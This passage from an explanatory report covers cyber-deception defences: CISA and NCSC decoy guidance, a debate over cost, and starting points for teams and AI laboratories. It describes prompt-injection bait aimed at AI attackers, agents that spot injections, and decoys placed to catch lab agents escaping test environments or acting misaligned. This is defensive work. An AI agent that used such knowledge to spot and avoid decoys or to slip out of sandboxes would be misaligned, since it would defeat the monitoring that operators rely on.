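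The response may also be too narrow. Cancelling one stolen key doesn't contain an agent that has already created a second login. The rule should therefore end every session on the affected account or machine and stop that account or machine from issuing new credentials until someone has investigated.

A sensible compromise is to automate actions that staff can easily undo, such as suspending an account rather than deleting it. For the few accounts the business can't run without, the rule can alert a person instead. This lowers *r* for the accounts an attacker most wants, so those accounts need the strictest prevention.

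### The American guidance

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American organisations on security, published its first guidance on decoys on 16 September 2026, after a wave of attacks on American water companies that summer. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*, reports that the guide is voluntary and meant for small and medium-sized organisations and defenders new to decoys.

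CISA presents decoys as an addition to Zero Trust, an approach in which the system trusts no user, device or part of the network by default and keeps checking each one. Zero Trust is mainly prevention, but it also assumes that some intruders will get in. According to *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026), CISA sees decoys as a way to test whether Zero Trust is working, since they reveal activity inside the network that shouldn't be there.

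Decoys may be especially useful where Zero Trust is hard to apply. In SC Media UK's *CISA Wants CNI Firms To Use Cyber Decoys*, a researcher at the security company Forescout says this is often true of the systems that run industrial equipment. Decoys can give defenders more places to monitor in these systems without disrupting operations.

CISA's guide covers decoys inside an organisation's own network rather than honeypots open to the internet. It rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high. *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the guide's suggested first steps, including false administrator credentials, decoy folders on executives' desktops and a spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a shared drive. CISA also recommends "breadcrumbs", such as a saved connection or a line in a settings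 file, that lead an intruder to a decoy. Ghifiardi's test supports this advice, since his agent ignored decoys beside its route but usually used one placed on it.

Another suggestion is to raise an alert whenever PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, starts on a computer whose user doesn't need it. This is passive detection, since the defender plants nothing, but like a decoy it should raise few false alarms.

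CISA tells organisations to use monitoring tools they already own, decide in advance how they will respond to each alert, and test their decoys with simulated attacks. It recommends setting up basic detection first and only later drawing intruders into a controlled environment to study them, because the later step requires isolated machines and skilled staff who can manage the legal risks. This advice fits the model well, since a decoy without a planned response has a high *d* and a low *r*.

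A decoy should suit the attacker. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Mascellino that her team planted a prompt injection in a vulnerable system, instructing any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven attacker the team tracked repeated the marker, while a human attacker opened the file containing the injection twice, recognised the bait and moved on. But the agents in the shibboleth study recognised every injection they met, so Morin's view that AI "can't help but follow instructions" is too strong. Her warning that distracting an attacker isn't the same as containing it is more reliable.

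### The British trials

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published early findings from its trials of decoys in working organisations. The work involved 121 organisations, 14 suppliers and ten product trials, in settings from cloud services to industrial systems. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that most of the organisations thought decoys could be valuable, particularly for detecting new kinds of attack, but that the trials lacked outcome measures.

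That gap is serious because it means the findings can't be used to set a realistic value for *d* or *r*, or to find out how many hours of work each detection took. They are evidence that organisations want decoys and can install them in many kinds of system, but weaker evidence that decoys reduce losses. *Beyond the Perimeter* (Nurcombe, 2026) calls the trials "impartial, real-world validation" of the method, but Nurcombe works for Horizon3.ai, which supplied decoys for the trials.

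Horizon3.ai's method of placing decoys is more persuasive. The company ran an automated attack on each customer's real systems, found routes that worked, and put fake credentials and database files along them. This should raise *d*, because a later intruder may well take the same route. The customer should also close the route where possible, and then look for the next one.

The NCSC also found that badly configured decoys can miss threats, give a false sense of security or create a way in for an attacker. Suppliers used terms inconsistently, and many organisations didn't know where to start. Decoys also need regular updates as the network changes, because a fake key named after a retired server is unlikely to fool an agent that has just listed all the servers.

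Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* describes a plan to deploy two million honeytokens, 200,000 simple decoys in cloud services, 20,000 on internal networks and at least 5,000 on the open internet. Deployments on that scale could provide the missing figures if the organisations record their false alarms, the intrusions the decoys caught and the ones they missed.

About 90% of the organisations preferred not to tell anyone that they use decoys. The NCSC points to evidence that attackers become less confident when they expect deception, and the Tularosa experiment and Tracebit's test of warned agents are consistent with this. Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance* reports that one customer's hired attackers took twice as long after being told about the decoys, though this is a single case from a vendor. An announcement could also backfire, because in Gans's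 model an attacker who expects more decoys has more reason to check for them. A defender who announces decoys should therefore make sure checking is difficult or sets off an alert.

### Are decoys worth a busy team's attention?

Most companies still don't use deception, though enthusiasm for it isn't new. The CyberWire's *Next-generation deception technology* describes a March 2018 panel of technology and security executives who leaned decisively towards calling it a "must-have".

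In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) likes deception technology but has watched several waves of interest come and go, and he doubts that this one will end differently. He hasn't seen the major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys, so decoys compete for time with measures that are mandatory. He cites an analyst's explanation for the lukewarm response in 2018, which was that deception was "just something else on their network" to deal with. Larger firms have since bought four of the five deception vendors that another analyst recommended in 2021, and some now include decoys in broader products.

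The catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the American standards institute, includes an entry for decoys. Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys* reproduces the entry's cautions that decoys need isolation so that malicious code can't spread from them, and that some uses may need legal advice. But a company can use the catalogue without adopting every control in it.

AI makes decoys more useful, as Zeltser accepts, but it also creates other urgent work, such as handling newly discovered flaws and deciding what employees' agents may do. A security team that is already behind may reasonably want to finish that work first.

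Advocates reply that a few decoys take very little time. In *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026), Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, calls them "very low-cost" and says they suit sectors short of money and staff. Tracebit suggests starting with one false credential and an alert that the team knows how to handle. Tracebit has a commercial interest in this advice, but it offers a free edition, and Thinkst's keys are also free.

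Decoys can also save the security team work. FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, says the team has to investigate an alert about unusual activity on a real employee's account, but can act immediately on an alert about an invented employee's account.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides picturing different projects. Zeltser has written elsewhere that deception can't be a one-off effort and that it might "only be practical for mature and well-funded parties". That is true of a network of convincing honeypots, which somebody has to maintain for years, but much less true of five false keys. Even those need occasional checks, though, and the organisations that would gain most from a cheap alarm often have nobody to respond to it. If decoys took 20 hours a year, they would be well worth the time for a team that responds quickly, but not for one that only reads its alerts on Monday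 morning.

Teams can avoid most of the conflict by following Zeltser's advice to add decoys to projects they are already working on, such as managing passwords or dividing up a network. An engineer moving real keys into a secure store can take a few extra minutes to plant a false one in the old location, where an intruder is likely to look.

### Where different organisations could start

A small team should spend most of its effort on prevention. It can delete unused keys, require a second proof of identity and keep backups in an account that ordinary administrators can't reach. These steps limit the damage even when nobody is available to respond. The team could then plant perhaps three false credentials, for example on an administrator's laptop, in a shared folder and beside the backups, and send the alerts to somebody's phone. An automatic rule could suspend the account or disconnect the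 laptop involved. The team should use one of the false credentials itself to check that the alert and any automatic response work. It should add honeypots and planted text only when it has time to maintain them.

A large company probably already has good logs and too many alerts. Its most valuable first step may be to measure *r* by setting off a decoy without warning on a Saturday night and timing the response. If the response takes three hours, more decoys won't help much, and the company should first work on faster alerts and automatic containment. It can then place decoys along routes its testers have used successfully. One person or team should be responsible for updating the decoys and keeping a list of which approved agents have touched them.

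Large companies also have the resources to experiment with traps that slow or mislead an agent, which could increase *r* by lengthening the lead time. But results vary so much between models that a company should test its traps against several strong ones, and shouldn't relax its prevention just because a trap worked against one of them.

A laboratory that runs powerful agents has a different problem, because it supplies the computers the agents run on and sometimes asks them to attack things. The incidents of 2026 suggest that it should first check, before and during each run, that the test environment is closed. It can then plant credentials that no test requires at the points where an agent would leave that environment, such as the network gateway and the store of real passwords.

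A laboratory can pause its own agents within a second, and wrongly pausing a test usually wastes only some computing time, so an automatic pause makes sense even if many alerts are false. *r* could then be close to 1, as long as the pause reaches every copy of the agent and every process it has started. The laboratory should also exclude records of these runs from its training data, or later models may learn which credentials to avoid.

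According to Tracebit, Anthropic uses honeypots in its security programme, OpenAI recommends deception against attacking agents, and Google DeepMind has proposed honeypots for detecting misaligned agents, meaning those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. A company that runs coding agents can use honeypots on a smaller scale by putting one fake key where its agents have no reason to look and holding any action that uses it.
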